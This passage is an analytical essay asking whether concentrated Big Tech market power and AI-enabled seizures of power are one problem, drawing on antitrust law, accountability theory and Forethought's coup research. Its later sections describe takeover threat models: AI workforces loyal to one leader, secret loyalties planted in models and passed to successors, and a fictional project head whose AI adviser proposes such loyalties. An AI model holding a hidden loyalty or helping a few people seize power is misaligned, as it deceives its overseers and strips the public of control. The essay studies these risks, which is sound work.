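# Whether Big Tech market power and AI-enabled seizures of power are one problem

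## What market power, coups and accountability mean in this dispute

Two groups of writers, who mostly work separately, worry about artificial intelligence (AI) concentrating power. Critics of the technology industry argue that a few companies control AI and answer to nobody for how they use it. AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI systems could cause disasters, fear that a handful of people could use such systems to seize control of a state or, in the extreme case, the world. Both complaints are about power that nobody can check, but that alone does not make them the same complaint.

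If Big Tech market power and AI-enabled seizures of power are one problem, people who want to break up large technology companies and people who want to prevent coups can campaign together for the same laws, but if they are two problems, a remedy for one may worsen the other. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how that could happen. Closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company's leaders to grab power but easier for government officials. An AI developer with no competitors would also face less pressure to skimp on safety, so someone who worries mainly about accidents might welcome a monopoly that an antitrust lawyer wants to break up.

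### Power, market power and antitrust

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. They borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that a person can carry out his own will despite resistance. A landlord who raises the rent over the tenants' objections has power in this sense, and so does a general. The definition covers money, votes, weapons and control over what people know, so it can apply to both a company and a junta. This breadth is also a reason for caution, because nearly everything in politics involves power in this sense.

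A firm has market power when it can set prices, terms or the direction of a technology without losing its customers to rivals. The US Supreme Court's definition mentions only price. The Justice Department withdrew *Competition and Monopoly*, its guide to US monopoly law, in 2009, but the guide still summarises the older court decisions well. It gives the example of a dry cleaner, some of whose customers will pay a little more rather than walk another block or two. The dry cleaner therefore has market power, but so little that nobody thinks the law should intervene.

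Monopoly power is a high degree of market power, enough to control prices or shut out competitors for a long time. US courts first look at the firm's share of its market. In a case against the aluminium producer Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough for a monopoly, that 60 or 64% was doubtful, and that 33% was certainly too little. Courts then ask how easily rivals could enter or expand, because a firm with a high share cannot keep its prices up for long if newcomers would undercut it. In a caution relevant to AI, the Justice Department added that where technology changes fast, a firm can have a high share today even if competition is strong over time, and a market may go through a series of temporary monopolies.

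Antitrust, which lawyers outside the US call competition law, is the law against monopolies and against agreements between rivals to limit competition. Suppose a town has two bakeries. If they agree on the price of a loaf, they break US law, whatever their reasons. If one bakes so well that the other closes, the survivor has done nothing illegal, even if it then charges more. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a company may have a monopoly and charge high prices, and it breaks the law only if it gains or keeps the monopoly by unreasonable methods. The FTC says the basic aim of these laws has for over a century been to protect the process of competition for the benefit of consumers, so that firms have good reason to keep prices down and quality up.

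Monopoly cases have a fairly modest aim. The judge asks whether a company has harmed competition, not whether it has become too powerful to govern.

### Coups

Political scientists use the word "coup" strictly. Powell and Thyne, who maintain a dataset of coups since 1950, count illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. In the familiar case, officers arrest the president and announce on television that they are in charge. A mutiny that doesn't challenge the head of government is not a coup attempt. The Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign in 1959, but Powell and Thyne (2011) don't count this as a coup attempt because Frondizi himself stayed in office.

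An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of control over a state by a small group that relies on AI systems in place of human supporters. *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the threat by the research organisation Forethought, lists the most likely plotters as leaders of frontier AI projects (those working at or near the limit of current capability), heads of state, and military officials. Of these, only military officials clearly fit Powell and Thyne's standard definition of a coup. The chief executive of an AI company is not part of the state apparatus, and a president who uses AI to escape the constitution is already the sitting executive, so he is not unseating one.

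A coup dataset that excludes plotters from outside the state will contain no coups by companies, however many there have been, so its totals give no reason for reassurance or alarm about companies.

Some of the fear is about more than control of a single state. Extreme power concentration means that a very small group makes the important decisions about humanity's future with no effective check. In Stead and Hobbs's version, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire the power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A coup in one country would fall short of this. As 80,000 Hours points out, no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government.

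### Accountability

Accountability means that those affected by a decision can demand reasons for it, and that someone can reverse it or punish whoever made it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens's 2007 article on European government, describes it as a relationship between an actor and a "forum", the person or body the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, court, superior or audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

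Accountability can include a claim to reasons, a way to sanction the person in charge, and a way to reverse their decisions or leave. The members of a tennis club have all three with their treasurer. When she presents the accounts each year, they can ask why the new roof cost twice the quote. They can vote her out. They can also cancel the rest of the building work, and any member can join another club. These three parts are worth distinguishing because an institution can do well on one and badly on the others.

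The duty to give reasons requires more than publishing information. Bovens denies that transparency amounts to accountability, since information can be public without any particular forum examining it. A company that posts a safety report on its website is accountable for the report's contents only if somebody is entitled to question them and the company is obliged to reply.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the ability to sanction. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be formal, such as fines or prison, or informal, such as public disgrace.

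Bovens classes reversal as a consequence, since a forum may be able to block or amend what the actor decided. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, which opens a survey of accountability in democracies, also lists the correction of decisions among the possible results. This section treats reversal separately because punishment can happen without repair. Voters who remove a government for building a bad dam still have the dam. Leaving is similar to reversal because both let people escape a decision, but leaving also hurts the party they leave. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, call it market accountability when investors withdraw their money or customers refuse to buy.

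This still leaves open who is entitled to an account. Grant and Keohane distinguish answering to the people who entrusted you with power from answering to the people your actions affect. They say the World Bank is closely accountable to the states that set it up, while its critics complain that it does not answer to the poor people its policies affect. Similarly, a company's managers hold power on behalf of stockholders, but Grant and Keohane see little reason to expect stockholders to object when the firm profits at the expense of outsiders. So a company that a critic calls unaccountable may answer quite strictly to someone, but not to the people the critic has in mind.

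Grant and Keohane also do not count every restraint as accountability. In the old European balance of power, states restrained one another by threatening force, and no state owed another an explanation. Competition between AI companies looks partly like this, since OpenAI does not have to justify itself to Google. A rival gives dissatisfied customers somewhere to go, but it does not oblige the company they leave to give reasons for its actions.

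### The two groups of writers

Scholars of AI ethics and of monopoly study companies as they are now. The AI Now Institute, founded in 2017, is a good example; several of its members went to the FTC in 2021 to advise its chair on AI. In a 2023 report, the institute called the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry the core problem with AI, and attributed the companies' hold on AI to their data, their computing power and their status as national assets. By "Big Tech" it meant mainly Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Its evidence concerns harms that are already happening, such as error-prone or discriminatory systems that help decide who gets a job or decent health care, and governments that came to rely on the companies' infrastructure during the pandemic. It wants companies to have to show that they are not doing harm, instead of leaving the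 public and regulators to look for the harm afterwards, as they must now.

Safety researchers ask what more capable systems would allow. Forethought's analysis concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields useful for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Safety researchers worry that such systems could do work for which plotters have always needed other people. 80,000 Hours agrees that power is already concentrated, and puts the wealth of the world's three richest men at around $1 trillion. But it stresses that power is still widely distributed, since over two billion people live in electoral democracies and no company earns as much as 1% of world GDP. It knew of only a few dozen people working on the AI-driven version of the problem and, as of September 2025, of one public round of grants, worth $4 million. The safety researchers'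 case rests mostly on argument and invented scenarios, which is hard to avoid with an event that has never happened but makes their claims harder to check than AI Now's.

The two groups have disagreed over which problems deserve attention. In 2023, the AI Now Institute insisted that AI's effects were a present concern, not a "philosophical futurist exercise". 80,000 Hours says most existing work on concentrated power deals with "more moderate forms" and considers the extreme form neglected.

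### Who builds frontier AI in late 2026

A frontier AI company builds models at or near the limit of current capability. In December 2026 the leaders are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google appears on the AI Now Institute's list of Big Tech. In 2023 the institute described AI start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that rented servers from the big companies and competed to be bought by one of them.

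The part about being bought has held up poorly, at least for Anthropic. On November 19, 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. It offered 980 million of them at $83 each, or about $81 billion. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), that beat the record of about $75 billion set in June by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. ABC News valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the day, whereas *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion in its headline. Both used a closing price of about $97 a share, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, about 18 billion and 13.4 billion. On either count Anthropic is enormous, but it is worth less than half as much as Apple ($5.1 trillion), Microsoft ($3.8 trillion) or Nvidia ($3.6 trillion).

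The part about dependence has held up better. AI developers need specialised chips and data centres to house them, and few firms supply either. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control over two-thirds of global AI computing capacity, so Google competes with the other frontier companies and could also rent computing capacity to them. By Judge Hand's yardstick, the market shares of Nvidia and TSMC would give a court more reason to suspect monopoly power than those of any model maker. The court would also have to look beyond market share, and either firm could argue that rivals are catching up.

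Anthropic's valuation measures what investors expect the company to earn, not how much control it has over people, and a high valuation does not give it command of soldiers. Since the flotation, Anthropic also answers to public shareholders, who can sell if they dislike what the management does. If Grant and Keohane are right about stockholders, most of them will dislike poor returns more than harm to strangers. A person who owns no shares and does not use Claude can read the company's published accounts, but has no more power than before to punish or undo its decisions.

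## The case that unaccountable corporate power is the root of both

AI developers depend on a few suppliers of chips and data centres. Critics of the technology industry conclude that a handful of companies decide what kind of AI gets built, who may use it and what risks everyone else must bear. Some add that catastrophes would also come from this concentration of power. On that view, a company that sells biased hiring software does less harm than one whose chief executive uses AI to take over a country, but both harms happen because nobody could stop the company responsible.

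### Why AI markets concentrate

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question uses all four. The application passes the question to a model, which runs in Microsoft's data centres on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC manufactured. There are many applications, and new ones appear all the time, but they depend on the lower layers, where there is much less choice.

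The chip layer is even more concentrated than Nvidia's and TSMC's market shares suggest, because TSMC also depends on a single supplier. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the smallest chips, at up to $200 million each. Narechania and Sitaraman see no obvious sign that ASML has exploited its position. But TSMC put Apple's orders ahead of those for networking and PC chips during a shortage.

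In the cloud layer, companies rent out computing capacity from warehouses full of servers. Only the largest firms can afford to build these warehouses, and customers find it hard to switch providers. They may have to rewrite software and hire people who know the new system, and some providers charge them to take their own data out. According to Narechania and Sitaraman, some businesses have said that even a 20% discount would not persuade them to move. The high cost of building and the difficulty of switching give a cloud provider far more market power than the dry cleaner has.

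The market for models concentrates for a different reason, which Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* using the economics of fixed costs. Training a model costs far more than producing an answer with it. By one estimate OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the cost of a ChatGPT conversation at a few cents. The training cost is spread over every answer sold, so the average cost of an answer falls as sales grow. If training costs $100 million and each answer costs one cent to produce, a company that sells a billion answers must charge 11 cents for each to break even. A company that sells a hundred billion needs only 1.1 cents, so it can undercut the smaller company and still make money.

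Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more could. Vipra and Korinek thought the market for the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly. They noted that a single producer would be the efficient arrangement, since a second company that trains a similar model is paying for the same work again. But the single producer would have great power over its customers. They also saw no obvious limit to the size of the market. One model can plan a holiday and check computer code, so its maker can spread the training cost over many industries. In the extreme case, companies would be competing for the entire economy.

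Data and talent raise the barrier further. The large technology companies control most of the data people generate online, including searches, emails and photographs, and a newcomer may have to hire engineers away from the leaders. Narechania and Sitaraman stress a feedback loop in which the first product on the market collects data from its users, improves, and attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek thought this effect was real but minor compared with the fixed costs.

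A start-up that cannot afford enough computing power can get it from a large tech company in exchange for some of its independence. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gave it the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud services, and Google invested in Anthropic and became its preferred cloud provider. In a November 2023 commentary for the European Policy Centre, a think tank, the centre's Georg Riekeles and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, called such deals one-sided. They expected the companies that dominated the last generation of technology to extend their monopolies into AI.

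The prediction about models has held up badly so far. A year later, Korinek and Vipra's revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), described "fierce competition" where they had earlier seen one clear leader. By then, sixteen developers had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons, users could be expected to prefer the top-ranked model's answer to the second-ranked model's only about 55% of the time. The trend has continued. The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over that period, the price of using a model of a given quality fell by nearly 80%. Companies that offer the best quality for the price keep that position for only a few months.

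The natural-monopoly argument depends on a training run producing a lasting lead. If a rival overtakes the leader within months, the leader has to pay for another training run before it has spread the cost of the first over enough customers. But the OECD lists models that help to improve themselves among the features that might make a lead last, and Vipra and Korinek had already raised the same possibility in 2023.

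The critics' description still fits the lower layers. The OECD calls chips and cloud structurally concentrated, and reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, with a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Open-weight models do not solve this problem because, as Narechania and Sitaraman point out, anyone who downloads one still needs chips and servers to run it at scale. Even the best example of successful entry required spending that few people besides Elon Musk could manage. His company xAI had a model in the top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as proof that the market is open to anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts".

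### How surveillance for profit becomes political power

Companies such as Google and Facebook grew by giving services away, recording what people did with them and selling advertisers access to the most likely buyers. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, argues in her early 2024 essay *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI* that today's AI boom is a legacy of that business. The advertising business left a few firms with vast stores of data and the infrastructure to process it. In her account, those firms also spent more than a decade influencing what researchers worked on and what counted as progress. The field came to value ever larger models, which only those firms could afford to build.

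Much of the vocabulary for this critique comes from Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019). Zuboff describes companies that record more about their users than they need to run the service, use the surplus to predict what those users will do next, and sell the predictions. Since a prediction is worth more if it comes true, the companies have a reason to steer people towards the predicted behaviour. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game whose makers charged businesses to send players to their premises. She calls the outcome a coup from above that overthrows the people's sovereignty but not the state.

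A company that can send a game's players to a café cannot necessarily change how they vote, but a company whose chatbot millions of people consult about their health, their work and the news has more chances to try. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash" their users, and said that the governance of such companies deserved "a lot of scrutiny".

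Narechania and Sitaraman describe more ordinary ways in which economic power becomes political power. If most people get their information through a few models, the owners of those models can influence which subjects people discuss. Big companies lobby against rules for their own industry and on broader questions such as tax and labour law. Concentrated industries also make a few individuals very rich, and they cite research on American politics which found that when the wealthy and the majority want different things, the wealthy usually get their way. Most of this evidence concerns business and wealth in general. On AI, Vipra and Korinek report that Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to place legal duties on the firms that use general-purpose models rather than the firms that make them. The OECD still counted lobbying among the risks to competition in 2026.

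Myers West says that these firms have more economic power than many nations, and doubts whether any single country could restrain them. She adds that where governments failed to agree on rules, the companies set up their own forums for writing standards. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report *Artificial Power* argues that the push to put AI products everywhere gives the companies, and the people who run them, power that goes well beyond their money.

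Other critics use the word "coup" in their titles. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, argues in *The Tech Coup* (2024) that technology companies have taken over work that governments used to do, such as defending against cyberattacks, without having to answer to citizens as governments do. Eryk Salvaggio's essay *Anatomy of an AI Coup* (2025) is about the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that President Trump created and Elon Musk led in practice. Salvaggio argues that replacing civil servants with AI moves decisions from officials who answer to the public to whoever controls the software, even if the software works badly. Hedges (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, introduces the historian Jill Lepore's new book as a study of the Silicon Valley elites who want automated systems to replace liberal democracy.

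None of this is a coup by Powell and Thyne's standard, because nobody tried to unseat an executive by illegal means. In Salvaggio's case, the executive had set up the office himself. "Coup" is a metaphor for a slow transfer of decisions, much of which governments agreed to. A minister who has handed a public service to a software company can in principle take it back, although after ten years that may be expensive and there may be no civil servants left who remember how to run it. The metaphor is a useful warning that voters can lose control without soldiers on the streets, but it is less helpful for deciding whether corporate market power and AI-enabled seizures of power are one problem, because calling the transfer a coup already assumes that they are.

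### The argument for a shared battle

The clearest attempt to join the two concerns is a March 2023 forum essay, *We are fighting a shared battle* (Deogin, 2023). Deogin, who answered readers' comments as Gideon Futerman, wrote it to persuade AI safety researchers to work with AI ethicists. At the time, many people in each camp thought the other was wasting everybody's attention.

Deogin argues that a few companies, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, make decisions that put large parts of humanity at risk, without oversight and without asking anyone. Deogin insists that this is a choice, and that the harm would stop if the companies stopped developing their systems and people stopped deploying them. The essay gives some evidence that the companies have not earned the trust society places in them. Google had dismissed prominent members of its ethics team, Microsoft had dismissed an entire ethics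 team, and some researchers kept building systems they themselves thought had a high chance of ending very badly.

Deogin then argues that this holds however capable AI turns out to be. Some ethicists call language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. If they are right, the companies are still doing harm by persuading hospitals, police forces and armies to rely on systems that make serious mistakes. The harm could be enormous if somebody connected such a system to nuclear weapons command. If instead the companies are close to building superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, developing it at all may be an unacceptable risk. In both cases, the same companies are responsible and exaggerated claims about AI make them more powerful.

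Deogin concludes from this that the political remedy is also the same, and that both camps should want to slow or halt research on the most advanced systems, reduce the hype, and bring the public and governments into the decision about whether to build them. The essay suggests using competition law, liability for harmful outputs, copyright suits and control over computing power. It also offers a precedent from Deogin's own field, solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight), where fairly small coalitions have reportedly held back development for at least a decade.

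One strength of the argument is that it does not require a monopoly. Eight companies competing fiercely can each release a dangerous system without anyone's permission, so the OECD's evidence that the market for models is contested does not count against Deogin's first claim. That evidence does weaken the case for antitrust as the remedy, because competition among eight companies already gives customers plenty of choice without giving bystanders any.

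Riekeles and von Thun reached a similar diagnosis through antitrust. Their EPC commentary followed the first international summit on AI safety, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. They complained that the summit offered nothing useful on "the dominant corporations that pose the biggest threat to our safety". They wanted competition authorities to investigate partnerships between large tech companies and start-ups, and to break them up where necessary. But they conceded that even a competitive market would have few makers of large models, because the models cost so much. They therefore also called for special legal duties on those companies, such as a duty to act in the interests of others or rules like those for public utilities.

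Riekeles and von Thun blame the same companies as Deogin does, but they criticised the summit for "fixating on far-flung existential risks" at the expense of everyday harms. They do not take AI-enabled seizures of power seriously enough to want a joint campaign against them.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and harsh critic of the AI industry, argues in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026) that building superintelligence without the public's consent is "a form of tyranny", whether it goes well or badly. If it goes badly, everyone may die. If it goes as the companies hope, Torres expects a small elite to control the technology, entrench itself and leave the rest of humanity behind. Torres also recalls that in 2016 Altman described a plan to let much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI has no such board, and its directors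 include current or former heads of large companies and foundations and a retired general.

Torres supports the claim about consent with opinion surveys. In one, the share of US employees with a favourable view of AI fell from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026. In another, half of US adults said that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, and only 10% said the reverse. Torres infers that the public would probably vote to end the enterprise. The surveys don't establish this, since people can worry about a technology and still vote to keep it.

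The consent argument also needs some limit, since nobody voted on the car or the smartphone and few people would call their inventors tyrants. Torres's argument is stronger when it draws on the companies' own forecasts. By Torres's account, Amodei puts the chance that his technology will kill everyone at 25%, and Musk puts it at 20%. Torres asks readers to imagine a fertiliser company announcing that its new compound might blow up and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would intervene rather than leave the matter to customers. People who impose a risk that large on strangers do seem to owe them a say, even if people who sell them phones do not.

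"Tyranny" is still a stretch. A factory that poisons a river endangers the town downstream without its consent, but it does not govern the town. The argument needs a further step from imposing risk to ruling, which Deogin does not supply and Torres only sketches. Korinek and Vipra state it most carefully. They write that if a company built AI that could do any intellectual task a human can, the market for its models could be the whole economy, and that a concentrated market would probably bring "an unprecedented accumulation of power" that extended into politics. They call this scenario speculative but think governments should prepare for it.

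Some politicians now make the combined case. Common Dreams reports that at a symposium in April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders warned about threats to jobs, the loneliness of young people who turn to chatbots, and mass surveillance, but said the greatest danger was that humanity could lose control of AI more intelligent than itself. His speech brought together roughly the concerns of the coalition Deogin wanted, though a coalition would also have to agree on a bill.

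### One cause, two harms

If Deogin's argument works, it shows that biased software and coups share some remedies, but not that those remedies would be enough for either problem. Alcohol causes both car crashes and liver disease, yet it would be odd to call them one problem. A tax on alcohol reduces both, while breathalysers and liver transplants each help with only one. Similarly, if unaccountable companies cause both biased software and coups, laws that act on the companies' power may reduce both, while tests for bias and guards against coups would each address only one.

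People who share the diagnosis do not always accept the shared remedy. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, agrees with Deogin that a small group of companies can do damage even if superintelligence never arrives. But he objects to the eccentric way these companies pursue AI, not to progress in AI itself, and he thinks innovation can continue once that is fixed. Deogin, by contrast, wants research on the most advanced systems to slow or stop.

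In a comment on Deogin's essay, David Mathers raised an underlying disagreement about the size of the harm. He argued that if AI is only a stochastic parrot, the expected harm from developing it is far smaller, and the benefits may well outweigh it. Wind farms, for example, harm wildlife, but that does not make them bad overall. Futerman replied that the essay was for people who already thought the risks too high, whatever their reasons. This reply preserves the case for the proposed coalition but considerably weakens the argument. It shows that people who have already decided to oppose these companies need not settle the nature of AI first, but it no longer shows that the question is politically irrelevant.

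Deogin's argument also assumes that companies are the main actors. The essay mentions armies and governments mostly as customers who have believed the companies' hype. Another commenter, keller_scholl, pointed out that opponents had restrained technologies such as geoengineering because no great power regarded them as a core national interest. The United States and China do regard AI that way. Deogin replied in 2023 that large models might be no more useful to armies than narrower systems, that private companies were doing nearly all the work, and that governments might come to see those companies as challengers to their own power.

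The first part of that reply looks weak in 2026, when Torres's complaints about AI include the US government's use of it to select targets in Iran. The last part may be right, and it creates a difficulty for the shared battle. If governments and AI companies are rivals for power, weakening the companies could strengthen the governments. Amodei has worried about government power too, and Futurism's *In Excelsis AI* quotes his warning that the AI tools democracies need against autocracies could "be turned inward to create tyranny in our own countries". He has an obvious interest in directing attention towards governments, but he also made the warning about "brainwashing" by companies.

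When a president or a general plots to seize power, the AI company may be an accomplice, an unwitting supplier, or the only party able to refuse. Corporate power cannot be the root of such a plot in the sense Deogin intends, although a company may have made the plot feasible by building the tools. The claim that unaccountable companies are the source of both dangers is therefore much weaker when the plotters already run a state than when they run a company.

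### Holding a monopolist and a coup leader to account

Accountability has three parts: giving reasons, facing punishment, and allowing reversal or exit. A monopolist can fall short on each. For example, a hospital might build its appointment system on the only good medical model available, and the model's owner might then cut off access. Vipra and Korinek warned that the provider of a widely used model could do this unilaterally, which could ruin businesses built on the model.

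The hospital can ask why, but the company need not give a proper answer unless their contract requires one, and the patients have no contract with the company. A court or regulator can demand documents if it suspects that the company broke the law. Leaving would not help the hospital in the short run, because no alternative is as good.

If the company cut the hospital off to protect its own competing product, a court might find that it abused its monopoly, fine it and order it to restore access. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that such cases can take years and deal with one abuse at a time, and that US judges have narrowed the relevant doctrines over the last forty years. If the company had an ordinary commercial reason, it may have done nothing illegal, and the hospital could then only hope that legislators change the law.

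Suppose a coup leader orders the same hospital to treat only his supporters. The doctors can ask for reasons, and he can ignore them or have them arrested. Patients can leave the country if he lets them. So far he resembles the monopolist, except that he backs his refusals with a threat of violence. But suing him would be useless, because he has replaced the judges or stopped obeying them. No regulator can fine him and no election is coming. Short of an uprising, foreign intervention or another coup, nobody can punish him or reverse the order.

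Under both a monopolist and a coup leader, the people affected have no enforceable right to an explanation and cannot easily leave. The state can still punish a monopolist and reverse its decisions, however slowly and unevenly, but once a coup leader has taken over the state, no higher authority remains to do either.

Catastrophic risk complicates this comparison in Deogin and Torres's favour. Punishment and reversal mostly come after the event, which works tolerably well when a hospital loses its software for six months but not when a disaster kills most of the people who might have sued. If a company risks a disaster of that size, courts give the public little protection, even when the company is law-abiding and has many competitors. Only an authority that can demand reasons beforehand, and refuse permission, would make the company accountable for the risk. In that respect a reckless company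 resembles a coup leader more than an ordinary monopolist does, because the public cannot undo what either the company or the coup leader has done.

Critics of corporate power would add that a rich enough company can weaken the courts and regulators that oversee it. It can lobby against new laws, hire away the officials who understand the technology, and become so necessary to the government that ministers hesitate to fine it. All of this makes it harder to punish the company or reverse what it has done. But a company that has lobbied successfully for a weak law still has to obey it, and the next legislature can strengthen the law. To be as unaccountable as the coup leader, the company would have to be able to ignore a court order and get away with it.

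## How AI could let a few people seize power, and how that differs from a monopoly

A ruler who ignores a court order needs other people to ignore it too. The police have to leave him alone, officials have to carry out the policy that the court struck down, and most of the public has to keep going to work, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's April 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that this dependence on other people spreads power through society, even in dictatorships, and that advanced AI could end the dependence.

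People refuse orders for selfish reasons as well as noble ones. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda on government use of AI, points out that American officials often don't want what the president wants. The law protects their jobs if they refuse to break it, and a later president may prosecute them if they obey. But refusal does not always work. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the next official in line fired the prosecutor instead.

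Soldiers' refusal matters most in a coup. In episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Davidson uses a theory from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how soldiers decide whom to obey. They don't want to fight one another, and they want to be on the winning side, so each obeys whoever he thinks the others will obey. Plotters therefore capture radio stations to make it look as if they have already won. A small force can be enough if everyone else stays in barracks. Forethought cites a 1967 coup in Dahomey (now Benin) that took 60 troops and a 1981 coup in Ghana that took ten soldiers.

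Judging by those numbers, the human check seems weaker than it sounds, at least in fragile states. It is much stronger in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to side with the constitution and coups almost never happen. Plotters who succeed also need cooperation afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. A regime with enough capable AI might not have to give up power, because it could use the AI to replace people who stopped cooperating.

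The AI workers would have to be numerous as well as capable, and Forethought's report estimates how many there could be. It uses a forecast that the largest AI company in 2030 will be able to perform about 10²³ calculations a second, and estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed no more computation than a brain to do the same work, the company could run between one million and ten billion workers. They would not sleep, so even one million would match about five million human employees. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and AI may turn out to need more than a brain for the same work.

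### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three developments that would make coups easier. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that openly obey them. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that other people rely on. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves.

An AI workforce could end up loyal to one person without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army rushes to buy robots to replace soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The robots are trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so they will carry out illegal orders in some circumstances. The head of state can plausibly defend this arrangement because he is commander-in-chief and drones have never checked whether orders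 were lawful. Davidson told AXRP that current US law might allow the military to program robots simply to follow the president, though he thinks this would violate the clear intention of the Constitution.

The three authors expect public pressure for AI systems that put the law first, especially in the army and the civil service. They doubt this pressure will be enough, partly because leaders will push for obedience and partly because "follow the law" is hard to write as an instruction. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may each claim the law supports them, and an AI system that refused every disputed order would be little use to a legitimate government.

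Developers can try to build the missing check into their software. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the document in which Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should behave. In it, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. But Anthropic could rewrite that instruction, a kind of control that generals don't have over their soldiers' consciences.

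An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the institution that uses it while pursuing somebody else's interests. Forethought considers the executives of a leading AI company the most likely people to create one. It fears that the company's AI systems will build the next generation of systems and pass the loyalty on, and that an army or a ministry will eventually buy the result. Forethought distinguishes this from a simpler kind of tampering, where a model misbehaves on a few chosen inputs. A secretly loyal system would adapt to situations nobody had planned for and keep working for the person it was loyal to.

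"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, said it would be very difficult to build secret loyalties into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Davidson added on the AXRP podcast that a company cannot know what tests somebody will run on a stored copy of its model five years later. A real army would also use hundreds of different systems, and its security staff would already be looking for sabotage by foreign spies. The host, Daniel Filan, said that an executive who has taught an AI system to hide its loyalties should wonder whether it is also hiding something from him. Davidson replied that the company could keep private tests that the system had never learned to pass, but he agreed that a company worried about this would hesitate.

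Exclusive access matters because people with equally capable AI could use it to resist a coup. Forethought argues that access might narrow because training costs keep rising, governments might merge the leading projects, and the first company to automate its own research might pull far ahead. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. If that happened, a company with a four-month lead would be ahead by roughly the difference between GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that wrote rambling paragraphs, and ChatGPT.

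The predicted fall in the number of frontier companies has not happened yet. The three companies that Forethought named as leaders in April 2025 are still ahead. But access can also narrow inside a company, which market statistics would not show. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Forethought expects companies to let fewer employees use the strongest models as those models become more dangerous, and fewer employees will need them once AI does the research. Five companies could compete hard for customers while only a handful of executives at each could use its best system without restrictions.

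Each development makes the others easier. An executive with AI systems that do research and are openly loyal to him could tell them to insert secret loyalties into other systems, with no human engineer to object. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI strategist could ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. A secretly loyal system could do slightly worse work for everyone except its master, which would in practice give him exclusive access to its best work.

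Forethought combines all three in a fictional story about Dr Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of a merged national AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He begins to fear that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, and his AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces adopt those systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves takes over. The story shows how somebody could become a dictator through steps that each seemed to him like a precaution, though it is not evidence of how likely this is.

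### Armies, elected leaders and private forces

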